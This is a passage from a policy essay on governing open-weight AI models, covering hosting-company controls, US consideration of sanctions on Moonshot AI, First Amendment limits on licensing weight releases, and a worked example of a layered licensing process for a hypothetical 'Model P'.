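Controlling hosting companies is more promising for large models, because most users don't own fifteen H200s, so they rent access from a company that runs the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act, and that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm. A hosting company can watch for hacking requests as well as the original developer can, but an attacker with some money can avoid hosting companies by buying hardware.

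The US government has considered acting against Chinese developers at several of these points. Lawfare reported in September 2026 that the government was considering whether to put Moonshot AI on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that others need a licence to supply, and whether to issue an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

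An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model. It would not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, and it might remove one of Moonshot's reasons to cooperate, as it did when it cut hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns more generally that closing access to open models moves the problem to places that are harder for governments to see and govern.

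### Licensing the release of weights

If few controls work after a model's weights are published, a government may want to require a licence before publication. In the United States, a licence requirement raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. People can read and discuss source code, such as that of PGP. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

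In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is a sensible precaution, since without them a court could strike down the whole system after years of work.

The classic protections are procedural. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a short fixed period, either approve a film or go to court, where the censor must prove its case and the court must decide promptly. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied this reasoning to export licences for encryption source code in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

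For AI models, such safeguards would mean published criteria, a deadline for officials, written reasons and a quick appeal. They would have addressed most of the complaints about the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A deadline of a few weeks would also force a government to have its testers ready in advance, because that is too little time to build a cyber range.

### A layered design, and one model's way through it

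Several of these ideas can work together, and Belfield describes the nearest existing proposal. Developers would notify the government before a training run above a compute threshold, independent testers would examine the model, and regulators could then authorise its release or demand more tests and safeguards. A developer that refused could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a large run. Adding a deadline and a review date would bring in the safeguards from free-speech law and prevent decisions from staying in force after the reasons for them had gone, as the computer limits of the 1990s did.

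Suppose a developer plans to train Model P, a general-purpose model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This is above a threshold of 10²⁶, so the developer notifies the licensing office in January, before training starts. The office issues a temporary licence that lets the developer's foreign engineers work with the unfinished weights.

A model trained with less compute could already have escaped notice at this stage. If the developer had distilled P from a rival's model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would not have had to notify anyone. Officials could keep the power to call in smaller models, as the European Commission does, but somebody would have to tell them which ones to look at.

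P's training ends in June, and testers get 30 days, the longest period of early access in the American executive order. With its refusals switched off, P solves 45% of a private set of hacking tasks, which is above the 25% at which the rules require a licence. The testers have no time for a laboratory trial in biology, so they rely on written questions and the opinions of experts, who disagree.

If the testers had used poor tools, P might have scored 20% and been exported without a licence. Foreign testers could offer a second opinion, and Britain's are among the best. But Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework lets developers share models with other governments.

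Officials then have 30 days to decide on four requests from the developer.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell online access abroad | Yes, with classifiers that block hacking requests | The developer can tighten the filters or cut users off |
| Put the weights in its own data centre in Norway | Yes, for a year, with security inspections | The developer keeps control, but thieves might get in |
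| Sell a copy to a foreign company | No | Nobody could enforce limits on the copy |
| Publish the weights | No, with a review after a year | Nobody could recall them |

The last decision would need a new law, because American rules exempt published weights. The biology result is not in the table. Nobody has shown whether P is dangerous or safe in biology, so officials would have to decide who bears the risk, and reasonable officials might disagree.

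The rule for a missed deadline matters more than the deadline's length. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed office will approve dangerous exports by accident, but if it counts as refusal, officials can block a model without giving a reason. The approach in *Freedman* avoids both problems by making the government go to court to refuse an export, though a judge would then have to assess secret hacking tests.

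The review takes place the following July. By then, a developer in another country has published an open-weight model that solves 50% of the same tasks. Keeping P's weights secret now protects very little, so officials let P's developer publish them. If no such model had appeared, but a new software tool had raised P's score to 70%, officials could have required stronger filters online and ended the licence for Norway.

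A layered system refuses licences to fewer harmless models than a compute threshold alone, but it also misses more dangerous ones. Suppose the threshold selects 90% of dangerous models, testers recognise 80% of those, and officials decide correctly on 90% of the models testers recognise. The system then stops about 65% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), because a later step cannot catch a model that an earlier one missed. Refusing a licence to every model above the threshold would stop 90% of dangerous models but also block every harmless model above it. Governments can narrow the gap by lowering the threshold and testing more models, which requires more money and testers' time but delays a harmless model by only about a month.
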